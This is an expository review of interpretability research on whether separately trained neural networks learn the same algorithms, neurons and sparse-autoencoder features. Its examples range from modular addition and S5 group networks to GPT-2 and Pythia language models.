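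$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, which is zero for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums differ. A clock with 59 hours has no exact opposites, but some pairs come close, and the network needs other circles to get those right. With only one circle left, accuracy fell to 32.8%, and with three it was 91.4%.

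The extra factor also distinguishes the methods. The score of the correct answer depended strongly on $a-b$ in the constant-attention network, but hardly at all in the other network. After the researchers isolated one circle of the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variance in its outputs and the Clock formula for about 75%. They then trained many networks with attention of intermediate strength and found a fairly sharp switch from one method to the other. In wider networks, the Clock appeared only with stronger attention.

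A modest change in design therefore seems enough to change the algorithm. But the comparison covers only networks that placed the numbers on nearly perfect circles, which were about a third of the one-layer networks and 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left these networks for later work.

### One algorithm or two

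McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. In both designs, nearly every neuron in the first layer receives a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$ with the same frequency:

$$\cos(wa + \phi) + \cos(wb + \psi)$$

A wave of frequency 17 on the 59-hour clock that peaks at 0 is next highest at 7 and 52, then at 14 and 45. This is because $17 \times 7 = 119$ is one more than twice 59, so a step of 7 hours takes the wave through two full cycles plus only 1/59 of another. The wave is therefore high at a family of numbers spaced 7 apart, which the paper calls an approximate coset. Waves of other frequencies are high at other families, and only the correct answer is near the peak of every wave.

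McCracken and colleagues compare this to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 has a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. The network does something similar using overlapping families instead of exact remainders.

They prove that a few random frequencies are enough, and that the number required grows only with the logarithm of $p$, the number of hours on the clock. For $p = 59$, their formula gives four frequencies for at least an even chance that the correct answer beats every other by a tenth of the maximum score. For $p = 3{,}481$, it gives seven. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew logarithmically with $p$. For $p = 66$, networks more often learned frequencies that share a factor with 66, for which the families are exact.

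However, the claim that the two methods are one algorithm is weaker than it sounds. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge in their proof that any wave-shaped neuron satisfies their theorem about approximate cosets. Two networks with wave-shaped neurons therefore count as running the same algorithm, no matter how they combine those neurons. The predictions about the number of frequencies are a better test because they could have turned out wrong.

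In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded a Clock and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained and examined all the neurons of one frequency together. In both networks, the inputs to these neurons formed a flat disc, with two dimensions accounting for over 99% of the variation. This is the shape expected if the network simply adds the two points. After repeating the comparison on hundreds of networks, they conclude that the Clock does not arise in practice. The networks could still differ in later steps, since Zhong and colleagues had measured a clear difference in the outputs.

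In a network that received the two numbers side by side, without adding them, the neurons instead formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which needs four dimensions. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count this as universal, because projecting the torus in the right direction gives the disc. But the shapes are clearly different by CKA, the measure that most comparisons of representations use. The CKA between them is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, if both networks use the same frequency and spread their neurons evenly.

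### Which frequencies a network learns

Networks of the same design also learn different frequencies, depending partly on their starting weights. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this under gradient flow for neurons that square their input and start with small weights. A neuron's random starting weights are a mixture of all the frequencies. At first each frequency grows independently, at a speed that depends on its strength and on how well the neuron's incoming and outgoing waves line up.

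In the simplest case, with the waves lined up and their sizes in balance, a frequency of strength $r$ grows at the rate $r^2$ in suitable units. Its strength after time $t$ is

$$r(t) = \frac{r(0)}{1 - r(0)\,t}$$

Suppose two frequencies in one neuron start with strengths of 0.0010 and 0.0011. By time 900 they have grown to 0.01 and 0.11, so the stronger one, which started 10% ahead, is now 11 times as strong as the other. The neuron ends up with only one frequency, and which one depends on a small chance difference in its starting weights. This lock-in occurs even without noise or finite training steps.

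Differences due to chance can average out across a whole layer. In an experiment by He and colleagues, a network with 512 ReLU neurons was trained on addition modulo 23. Almost every neuron learned a single frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11. If every seed gives all 11, the networks learn the same set of features, even though chance determines which neuron learns which frequency. But McCracken and colleagues found that networks learn only a handful of frequencies if they have a second hidden layer or can adjust how they encode the input numbers, though the researchers do not know why.

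Two networks that run exactly the same algorithm can have very low similarity scores if each uses only a few frequencies. If each network encodes the numbers with five of the 29 frequencies, all equally strong, the CKA between their encodings is the fraction of their frequencies that they share. This averages 0.17 when the frequencies are chosen at random, and it is zero when the networks have none in common.

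However irreversible training is, it cannot make every seed learn the same frequencies here, because the task is symmetric between them. Doubling every number on the clock turns 3 + 4 = 7 into 6 + 8 = 14, which is still correct. When $p$ is prime, such multiplications can turn any frequency into any other without changing the task. The random starting weights also have the same distribution for every label, so training cannot favour one frequency on average. The differences between seeds are therefore evidence against universality only in a narrow sense, much like differences in the order of neurons.

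Whether modular addition supports universality thus depends on the level at which one compares the networks:

| Level of description | Agreement between trained networks |
|---|---|
| Function | All answers are the same |
| Abstract algorithm | The same wherever the neurons are waves |
| Shape of the first layer | A disc or a torus, depending on the design |
| Set of frequencies | Varies with the seed, unless the network learns all of them |
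| Frequency of a given neuron | Varies with the seed |

### Combining other operations

Some tasks give a network choices that no relabelling can make equivalent. A group is a set of operations with a rule for combining them. Modular addition is one example. Another is S5, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. The network receives two rearrangements and must output their combination.

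*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposes a method that works for any group. It assigns a matrix to every operation so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the operations. Mathematicians call this a group representation, which is unrelated to the representation in a network's layer. To combine $a$ and $b$, the network multiplies their matrices. It then multiplies the result by the inverse of the matrix for each candidate answer $c$ and adds up the diagonal entries. This sum is largest for the correct answer. For clock faces, the matrices are rotations and the sum is $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$, so the method is the same as the Clock.

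Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on seven groups, using four seeds per group, and found signs of this method in all of them. In their main S5 network, two group representations accounted for 85% of the variance in the outputs, and removing the other 15% did not change the loss.

They distinguish two forms of universality. Strong universality holds if all models trained in similar ways have the same features and circuits. Weak universality holds if the models follow the same underlying principles but implement them in partly arbitrary ways. Their evidence supports only the weak form. Across 50 seeds on S5, the networks differed in which group representations they learned and how many. Most often a network learned two, the "sign" representation, which records whether a rearrangement is odd or even, and the "standard" representation, which uses four-by-four matrices. No network learned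 a six-dimensional one.

These differences are better evidence of lock-in than the frequencies are, because relabelling the five objects doesn't turn one of these group representations into another. S5 also has a second four-dimensional representation, which according to Chughtai and colleagues gives better performance for the same total size of weights, but networks learned it less often than the standard one. They trained the networks with weight decay, so if training had settled on the best compromise between accuracy and small weights regardless of its history, we would expect the opposite.

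Even so, Chughtai and colleagues think real tasks may have a "periodic table" of universal features, with each network learning some of them. This would be less useful than the table that Olah and colleagues imagined, because researchers who knew the table still wouldn't know which entries a particular model contains.

### Two readings of the same network

Comparing the algorithms also depends on researchers reading them correctly. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on S5 and reported a different algorithm, in which the network tracks where individual objects end up.

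Suppose a neuron checks whether object 1 lands in place 5. It adds one number for where the first rearrangement puts object 1 and another for which place's object the second rearrangement moves to place 5. Each number is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, and the two cancel if the places match. A match might give 2 − 2 = 0, and a mismatch 2 + 4 = 6. When the neuron fires, it rules out place 5 for object 1. ReLU also turns negative totals into zero, so the network needs other neurons with the signs reversed to detect those mismatches. Checking all 25 combinations of object and place is enough to identify any rearrangement.

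Stander and colleagues supported this account with experiments that altered the network. They wrote that they needed "extensive effort" to understand why their interpretation differed from Chughtai's.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that the matrices in these networks rearrange a small set of learned vectors, which both teams had missed. For the standard representation of S5, the set is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and multiplying by a matrix rearranges them just as the corresponding group element rearranges the five objects. The two accounts therefore describe much of the same calculation.

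Wu and colleagues checked their explanation by turning it into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's weights without testing every input. The guaranteed accuracy was at least 95% for 45% of their S5 networks, whereas the earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. For the other networks, either the explanation is incomplete or the bound is too loose.

Wu and colleagues could find this out because S5 has a complete mathematical theory. No such theory exists for dog photographs or English sentences, so in larger models it would be much harder to tell whether two different explanations describe different algorithms.

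### Delayed and steady learning

Another way to test for the effects of training history is to train networks to the same solution in different ways. *Grokking vs. Learning* (Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues, 2025) did this by changing only the size of the starting weights. Accuracy on new examples rose steadily along with training accuracy when the starting weights were small, but rose much later when they were large, as in grokking.

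One task used the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet in which each point on a grid has a spin that points up or down. At low temperatures neighbouring spins mostly point the same way (the ordered phase), and at high temperatures they are random (the disordered phase). The network had to classify 16 by 16 snapshots of the grid by phase. On both routes it learned to calculate the energy, which depends on how many neighbouring spins point in opposite directions. Most neurons in the final hidden layer correlated almost perfectly with the energy, positively or negatively. The match was less exact in the delayed runs, where several neurons in three runs followed the total magnetisation instead.

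The other task was addition modulo 113. Manning-Coe and colleagues scored how far each neuron concentrates on one frequency. The score is 1 if all the neuron's weight lies in a single sine or cosine, and 1/2 if the weight is split evenly between the sine and cosine of one frequency. The average was 0.43 for delayed learning and 0.53 for steady learning. The researchers conclude that both routes lead to the same features. Both do lead to the same kind of feature, but this score doesn't show whether the networks learned the same frequencies.

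The networks differed more in how efficiently they stored what they had learned, which the researchers tested by deleting the smallest weights. With strong weight decay, some networks stayed at 95% accuracy with 5% of their weights. Networks that had started with weights twice as large needed 32%. *Same features, different encodings*, a conference abstract by Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and Stapleton, puts the difference in efficiency at up to a factor of ten. It also reports that the features were the same on both routes in a third task, MNIST.

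But in the most compressible networks, the concentration score fell almost tenfold. The 2025 paper interprets this as the frequency features breaking down. The largest difference in encoding therefore comes from networks that no longer clearly have the same features.

This study also provides a rare result on batch size: with batches of 200 instead of 64, steady learning no longer had an advantage in compressibility. Weaker gradient noise may be the reason, but the larger batches also cut training from about 140,000 steps to 45,000, because the number of passes through the data stayed at 1,000.

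### Networks that draw the same picture

The possible solutions to arithmetic tasks are all fairly orderly. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) argues that networks trained with SGD are often badly organised inside even when their outputs are right. According to its "fractured entangled representation" hypothesis, SGD tends to split what should be one function into redundant pieces, which become mixed up with functions that should be independent. The paper compares SGD-trained networks with evolved networks that draw the same image but are organised differently inside.

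The comparison illustrates that a network's output reveals little about its internal structure, but it may not generalise. Reusable parts are of little use in a network that draws one picture, while a model with many tasks may have to share parts between them. Evolution and SGD also differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of noise or step size. Evolution is also irreversible, since selection discards the losing variants, so irreversibility alone doesn't determine how a network is organised. Universality doesn't imply tidy structure either, since two SGD networks could be fractured in the same way.

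### Using these tasks to test erasure

Most of these studies varied the seed, the design or the size of the starting weights, but none measured how the learning rate or gradient noise affects agreement between seeds. S5 would be a good task for measuring this, because researchers already know which group representations are available and can detect them automatically. They could train 50 networks at each of several learning rates and count how often two seeds learn the same set of representations. Agreement should rise with the learning rate if larger steps erase the effects of chance early in training, and stay about the same or fall if the choice of representations is fixed early.

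As in the experiment proposed for image networks, the researchers would need some random labels to keep the gradients from vanishing, because the main S5 network of Chughtai and colleagues ended with a loss of only about 0.000002. The result might still not carry over to large language models, which are far bigger and never fit all their training text.

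## Comparing neurons and dictionary features across trained models

Unlike S5 networks, networks trained on photographs or English text have no known list of possible features. To find out what two copies of such a network have in common, researchers look for pairs of neurons, one in each copy, that respond to the same inputs.

### Matching neurons by their activations

Most later studies follow the method that Li, Yosinski and colleagues introduced in *Convergent Learning* (2015). They trained four AlexNet-style image networks from different random weights, and each classified about 58.7% of ImageNet's validation images correctly. The researchers then showed the same images to two of the networks and, for each layer, computed the correlation between every neuron in one and every neuron in the other. Correlation doesn't depend on the overall size of the activations, so a rescaled neuron still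 matches its counterpart.

They paired the neurons in two ways. One-to-one matching gives each neuron a different partner and maximizes the total correlation. Many-to-one matching lets several neurons share a partner. Suppose one network has six neurons that respond to human faces and the other has five. One-to-one matching pairs one of the six with an almost unrelated neuron, while many-to-one matching pairs it with the closest face neuron.

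In the first layer, 17% of neurons had no partner with a correlation above 0.5. The share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% in the next three layers and fell to 75% in the fifth.

A neuron without a partner may still respond to something that the other network represents with several neurons. Li and colleagues tested this by predicting each neuron from a weighted sum of neurons in the other network, with a penalty that kept most of the weights at zero. Good predictions took an average of 4.7 neurons in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. In the three deeper layers, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and the researchers did not know why. They concluded that the networks learn the same small subspaces but choose different axes within them.

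### Universal neurons in GPT-2

The best of many thousands of candidates can have a fairly high correlation by luck, so a match needs a baseline. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five copies of GPT-2 medium trained from different seeds. Each copy has 98,304 hidden neurons. The researchers recorded the neurons' activations on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). For each neuron $i$ in one copy, they computed the excess correlation

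$$\varrho_i = \frac14\sum_{m}\Big(\max_j \rho^{m}_{ij} - \max_j \bar\rho^{m}_{ij}\Big)$$

where $m$ runs over the other four copies. The first term is the neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in copy $m$. The second is its highest correlation after a random matrix, which acts roughly like a rotation, has mixed the neurons in each layer of that copy. If single neurons meant no more than arbitrary mixtures of neurons, the excess would be about zero. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if the excess is above 0.5.

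Only 1,253 neurons passed, or about 1.3%. The share was almost the same in Pythia-160M, another language model, but higher, at 4.16%, in GPT-2 small. A universal neuron usually had a good match in all four other copies, since its best and worst correlations with them differed by only 0.105 on average.

The universal neurons were unusually easy to interpret. Many respond to one word. For 18 of the 26 letters, a neuron responds to the letter itself and, less strongly, to tokens that begin with it. Others track the previous token, the position in the text, grammatical properties such as negation, or topics such as medicine. In the later layers, almost all of them raise or lower the probability of a set of related next tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050. Neurons that raise probabilities become common from about halfway through the network, and neurons that lower them dominate at the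 very end. This pattern was nearly the same in all five copies.

This strict criterion does not count a feature that one copy represents with a single neuron and another spreads over five, even though both copies have it. So although about 1% of neurons recur, the share of features that recur could be much higher.

### Why aligned layers can have unmatched neurons

Under Ziyin and Chuang's theorem, two linear networks agree only up to a rotation, because training with SGD does not favor one rotated solution over another. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons with independent, equally variable activations, and the second network's layer is a random rotation of it. The two layers have a CKA of 1, but the correlation between neuron $i$ in one and neuron $j$ in the other is a single entry of the rotation matrix, typically about 0.03 in size. The largest of the 1,000 correlations for neuron $i$ is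 only about 0.1. The excess correlation is zero on average, so the networks would share no neurons that meet the criterion for universality.

Small groups of neurons would not match either, because the rotation mixes the whole layer. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) compared groups of neurons by the subspace their activations span, and Gurnee and colleagues cite it as finding "very low similarity" between seeds. The mixing may partly explain this early negative result.

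A nonlinear function such as ReLU or GELU restricts this freedom because it acts on each neuron separately. Gurnee and colleagues measured neurons just after such a function, where matches are at least possible. A transformer also has a residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. No such function acts on the stream directly, and the random starting weights favour no direction in it, so even if two models trained from different seeds learn the same features, we should expect them to store those features along unrelated directions.

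### Matches between different model families

Universal neurons are rare, even though the nonlinearity would allow far more of them. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, offer an explanation based on superposition. They compared models with up to about 30 billion parameters from different families, including Pythia, OPT, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5, so the models differ in training data and design as well as in seed. Two neurons count as a match if each is the other's most correlated neuron.

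This rule sets no minimum correlation, and any two networks will have at least one match because the most correlated pair always qualifies. Dravid and colleagues therefore ran it on untrained networks too. They found few matches, and the number did not grow consistently with size. In trained models, the number of matches grew as a power of the number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matched ones, so the matched share falls to about 40% of what it was.

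Their explanation starts from features whose importance falls with rank $r$ as $r^{-\beta}$, where $\beta$ is greater than 1. A network of $N$ neurons has a limited budget, proportional to $N$, for isolating features in neurons of their own. If it spends the budget to best effect, feature $r$ gets an isolation of

$$s(r) = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1$$

and features beyond the cut-off $r_0$ stay mixed with others. Adding up $s(r)$ over all isolated features gives a total that grows as $r_0^\beta$. This total must equal the budget, so $r_0$ grows as $N^{1/\beta}$. Moving the cut-off outwards is expensive because the features already inside it become purer as well. An exponent of 0.6 corresponds to $\beta \approx 1.7$.

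The model also predicts that matched neurons become more selective in larger networks while the rest remain mixed, and the measurements are consistent with this. One matched neuron in Pythia-6.9B distinguished JavaScript from code in other languages almost perfectly. An unmatched neuron that also responded to JavaScript did little better than random selection.

However, the derivation assumes that all networks share the same features in the same order of importance, so it can explain how many neurons would match if features were universal but can't show that they are. Model size doesn't account for every difference either. GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M are about the same size, yet Gurnee and colleagues found more than three times as many universal neurons in GPT-2 small.

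### Language models retrained from new seeds

Few laboratories train the same language model twice. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides the best public collection of repeated runs, with ten at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and about 150 checkpoints per run. The seed changed both the starting weights and the composition of the batches, so differences between these runs can't be traced to either alone. Earlier collections include 25 BERT models and ten GPT-2 runs. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses two newer families, DataDecide and Delphi, whose members differ only in their seed.

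Accuracy hardly depended on the seed. Only two of the fifty runs were outliers, both with 410 million parameters, and in both the loss had jumped suddenly during training. Individual answers varied much more. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

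At the end of training, $\kappa$ was about 0.5. With four equally popular options, chance agreement is 25%, so two seeds would give the same answer to about 62% of questions. Equal accuracy alone wouldn't produce this much agreement. Two models that each got half the questions right, independently of each other and with random errors, would have a $\kappa$ of only 0.11.

Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read properties such as part of speech or sentiment from a model's activations. The probes extracted about the same amount of information from every seed, and the researchers conclude that representations remain similar across seeds. But they trained a separate probe for each model, so each probe could adapt to that model's directions. The result shows that the same information is present in each model, but provides little evidence about whether individual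 features match.

Other comparisons also find that models trained from different seeds are similar overall but differ in details. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with three seeds, again varying both starting weights and data order. The models' average scores on standard tasks differed by at most 0.5 points, but their scores on a grammar test differed by 1.6 points. In *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), four seeds of a small model ended with very similar large-scale structure, although one part of that structure developed differently in two of the seeds.

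Even within a single run, the components that produce a behaviour can change after the behaviour has settled. According to *Representational drift in a code model* (2026), Yao and colleagues tracked subject-verb agreement in ten seeds of Pythia-410M and found that accuracy settled by step 2,000, but the attention heads performing the task kept changing in every seed. Universal neurons seem to be more durable. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that over 80% of them were still universal at later checkpoints. It also found that removing them made the model's predictions significantly worse.

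*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) mentions work showing that language models can retain fingerprints of their training seed. The seed often sets the data order as well as the starting weights, so these fingerprints need not come from the starting weights.

### Retraining only the dictionary

Sparse autoencoders should avoid the problem of mixed neurons because they can learn features in any direction. But their own training adds a second source of variation, which researchers can measure by training several autoencoders on one fixed network.

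Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared two autoencoders trained on one layer of Pythia-160M. Each autoencoder had 32,768 dictionary entries. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and they differed only in their random starting weights. Each entry has an encoder direction, which detects a feature, and a decoder direction, which adds that feature to the reconstructed activation. Paulo and Belrose matched the entries of the two autoencoders one to one by the cosine similarity of their encoder directions, and then again by that of their decoder directions. They called an entry shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

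The autoencoders shared only 42% of their entries. Random directions would give almost no matches, because the layer has 768 dimensions and even the closest of 32,768 random directions typically has a similarity below 0.2. In a dictionary of 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B, 30% of entries were shared. The autoencoders therefore overlap far more than chance would predict, but far less than they would if each recovered one true list of features.

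Some of the unmatched entries were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of 0.10 to it and responded to fragments of longer words. Even with nine autoencoders, on average about 35% of a dictionary's entries appeared in none of the other eight.

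Earlier work on GPT-2 found that autoencoders shared over 90% of their entries. Paulo and Belrose attribute the difference partly to smaller dictionaries and partly to the type of autoencoder. The older type penalises the total size of the coefficients, while the newer TopK type keeps only the $k$ largest. TopK dictionaries depend more on the seed. They also report that DeepMind started every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, from the same seed. Some matches between autoencoders in that collection may therefore come from the shared seed.

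### Larger dictionaries

Later results confirm the effect of size. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) retrained a dictionary of just 15 entries with five seeds, and on average 93.3% of entries matched. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared seeds at three sizes:

| Entries | Active at once | Matched across seeds | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 470 | 91.8% |
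| 4,096 | 32 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

The largest dictionary also had twice as many entries active at once, which Paulo and Belrose say lowers agreement by itself. Even so, it had by far the largest number of reproducible features. As with neurons in larger models, the number of reproducible features grows while their share shrinks. Paulo and Belrose write that autoencoders seem to diverge with increasing scale, which is true of the share but not the number.

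### Different directions in the same subspace

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, again changing only the starting weights. For each entry in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. On average, about 75% of them did. This figure is not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because they also required the encoders to match and used a larger dictionary on a different model.

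About 52% of entries reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them. Removing unstable entries hurt the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable entries to make up for their lower activity. Unstable entries also tended to respond to surface details such as particular strings of letters.

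An autoencoder can learn different dictionary entries from different seeds even when the structure they represent is the same. Suppose a model stores the hours of a clock as points on a circle, and the autoencoder covers that plane with three directions 120 degrees apart. The directions might be at 0, 120 and 240 degrees with one seed, and at 60, 180 and 300 with another. Both dictionaries can represent every point on the circle, but each direction in one is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbour in the other, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so no entry counts as a match.

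Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this. The unstable entries occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the main dimensions from one seed also accounted well for the unstable entries of other seeds. In artificial data with 20 features confined to a plane, each entry for those features reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while entries for features outside the plane almost always reappeared. They don't claim that every unstable entry in a real model arises this way.

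In autoencoders trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, very few entries were stable, although automatically written descriptions of them could still score well. An entry's description can therefore be convincing even if the entry arose by chance in one run.

An autoencoder is itself a small network, so these runs also test whether training erases the influence of the starting weights. With more training, the share of unstable features fell at first, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. If training were slowly erasing that influence, we would expect the share to keep falling. The plateau looks more like lock-in, where the starting weights have a lasting effect on the trained network. This fits Paulo and Belrose's view that the autoencoder's loss has many separate minima.

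### Making dictionaries agree

Several methods aim for more consistent dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues list some that tie the entries to examples in the data, put them in a fixed order, or train on text the model itself has written. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) penalises the autoencoder's weights. Gerasimov and colleagues' own method collects entries from many seeds, keeps the most reproducible ones, and briefly trains a new dictionary starting from them. Its reconstructions were nearly as good as an ordinary dictionary's. The older penalty on coefficient size also gives very stable entries, with 81% stable in one test, but its reconstructions were clearly worse.

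Dictionaries can agree just because every autoencoder started from the same seed, so agreement is not sufficient evidence that a dictionary is right. A better test is whether matched entries have the same effect on the model's output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests this by removing the contributions of matched entries and comparing how the output changes. In the image model DINOv2, the share of pairs that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

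### Dictionaries for different networks

Comparing directions becomes unreliable when the underlying network also changes. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) trained an autoencoder on the residual stream of one Pythia-70m model and applied it to eight others with different seeds. In most layers, its reconstructions were worse than predicting the average activation. McCann then fitted a rotation from each model's activations to those of the first. With the rotation applied, the autoencoder explained 85% to 99% of the variance. The rotations looked random, as expected if each seed sets its own orientation.

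The recovery is weaker evidence of shared features than it seems. In a smaller model, the autoencoder explained 94% to 98% of the variance of random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. A rotation that lines up the covariances could therefore give a high score without matching any features. McCann's comparison of when each entry is active is more informative. The average correlation between seeds rose from below 0.08 in every layer before the rotation to between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, when between 15% and 51% of entries had a correlation above 0.5, depending on the layer.

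McCann also reports that dictionaries trained separately for different seeds had decoder similarities of 0.91 to 0.93. This is hard to reconcile with random rotations, which should leave the best similarities below 0.2 in 512 dimensions. The similarities may be high because the autoencoders started from the same random weights and their decoders changed little during training, as could happen in Gemma Scope.

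A joint dictionary, or crosscoder, avoids the need for a rotation. As *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) describes it, a single set of coefficients reconstructs the activations of two models on the same input:

$$h_A \approx b_A + \sum_i f_i\,d_i^A, \qquad h_B \approx b_B + \sum_i f_i\,d_i^B$$

Each entry has a separate direction in each model, so a shared feature can have different directions in the two models. If $d_i^A$ is long and $d_i^B$ is almost zero, the entry belongs to model A alone. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses the same idea to follow features across checkpoints of one training run.

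But the method can favour shared entries. If only a fixed number of entries may be active, a feature present in both models takes up one place when it is stored as a shared entry, but two when each model has a separate entry for it. Some versions also penalise designated shared entries only a tenth to a fifth as much as other entries. The proportion of features found to be shared therefore depends partly on these settings, as well as on the crosscoder's random seed. Training a crosscoder on one trained and one untrained model would show how many shared entries appear when the models have little in common.

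To separate variation between autoencoders from variation between networks, a researcher could train several autoencoders on each of several networks and match dictionary entries by when they are active. Agreement between autoencoders trained on the same network sets a ceiling for agreement across networks. Only agreement below that ceiling would be evidence that the networks have different features. For a lower baseline, *PhysSAE* (2026) matches random dictionaries of the same size, though untrained networks would be a stricter control.

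### What to expect in a retrained copy

A retrained copy of a language model should have similar accuracy and encode the same kinds of linguistic information. It should also have similar families of neurons at similar depths, such as neurons near the final layer that suppress particular tokens. Features that activate often and have a large effect on the output are the most likely to reappear.

The locations of neurons and features will not carry over from one trained model to another. Neuron 945 in layer 23 of one GPT-2 medium controls how confident the model is in its predictions, but a separately trained copy could have that neuron in another position, or spread its function over several neurons. The same applies to steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. When McCann applied three vectors from one Pythia-70m model to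 the others without rotating them, they altered the predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as in the original. Researchers would have to find each direction again or fit a rotation first, and then check that it has the intended effect.

Dictionaries are least reliable for rare features. If a dictionary has no feature for deception, for example, the model may still represent it, since the same autoencoder trained from another seed might have found it. Anyone relying on a missing feature as evidence should train several dictionaries. Checking whether the finding holds for retrained networks is harder because most models come without copies trained from other seeds, as *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) acknowledges.

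## Comparing whole representations across trained models

Since most published models have no copies trained from other seeds, researchers usually compare models that differ in size, design, training data and task. These models have no weights or neurons in common, but researchers can still compare any two of them by which inputs they represent similarly, even if one model processes photographs and the other only captions.

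### Neighbours among pictures and captions

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and types of input, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things, and the shadows here stand for data such as photographs and sentences.

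Their main test used 1,024 images from Wikipedia and the captions that belong to them. A vision model turns each image into a vector, and a language model does the same for each caption. For each item $i$, let $N_A(i)$ be the $k$ images closest to image $i$ in the vision model and $N_B(i)$ the $k$ captions closest to caption $i$ in the language model. The score is the average overlap of the two lists:

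$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}, \qquad n = 1024,\quad k = 10$$

Two models that always pick the same ten neighbours score 1. Two unrelated models score about 10/1023, or 0.01.

The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The vision models were transformers trained on different tasks, such as classifying images, filling in hidden patches, or matching images with captions, as CLIP does. Huh and colleagues scored every pair of layers and kept the highest score. Language models that predicted text better had more neighbours in common with the vision models, but the scores reached only 0.16.

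In a comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on more of 19 test tasks had more similar representations, while those of weak models varied more. However, 56 of the 78 were trained on image collections from two earlier projects, and many of those collections were artificial, so some of the variety among the weak models may come from their unusual data.

Huh and colleagues tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend. They argue that CKA is too strict, because it also counts how far apart a model places unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. Ziyin and Chuang cite Huh and colleagues' score of 0.16 as a CKA of about 0.2, but that score measures the overlap of neighbours and is not comparable to CKA.

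### Three proposed causes and a fourth

Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for convergence. The first is that larger networks can get closer to the best representation for an objective, if one exists. The second is that each additional task rules out some representations. The third is a bias towards simplicity, which they expect to grow with network size.

They also describe an idealised case in which the training objective alone fixes the representation. A contrastive network learns a vector $f(x)$ for each observation, so that observations that tend to occur together get a large inner product. At the optimum, up to a constant,

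$$f(a)^\top f(b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

If two things occur together twice as often as they would by chance, the right-hand side is log 2, or about 0.69. If images and captions were both complete, one-to-one records of the same events, they would have the same co-occurrence probabilities, and the two sets of vectors would differ by at most a rotation.

This argument doesn't depend on irreversibility. The loss depends directly on the inner products, so there is no continuous set of equally good solutions with different similarities, and gradient flow would find the same representation if it reached the optimum. But the argument covers only the final layer, and the hidden layers before it can still be rescaled without changing the output.

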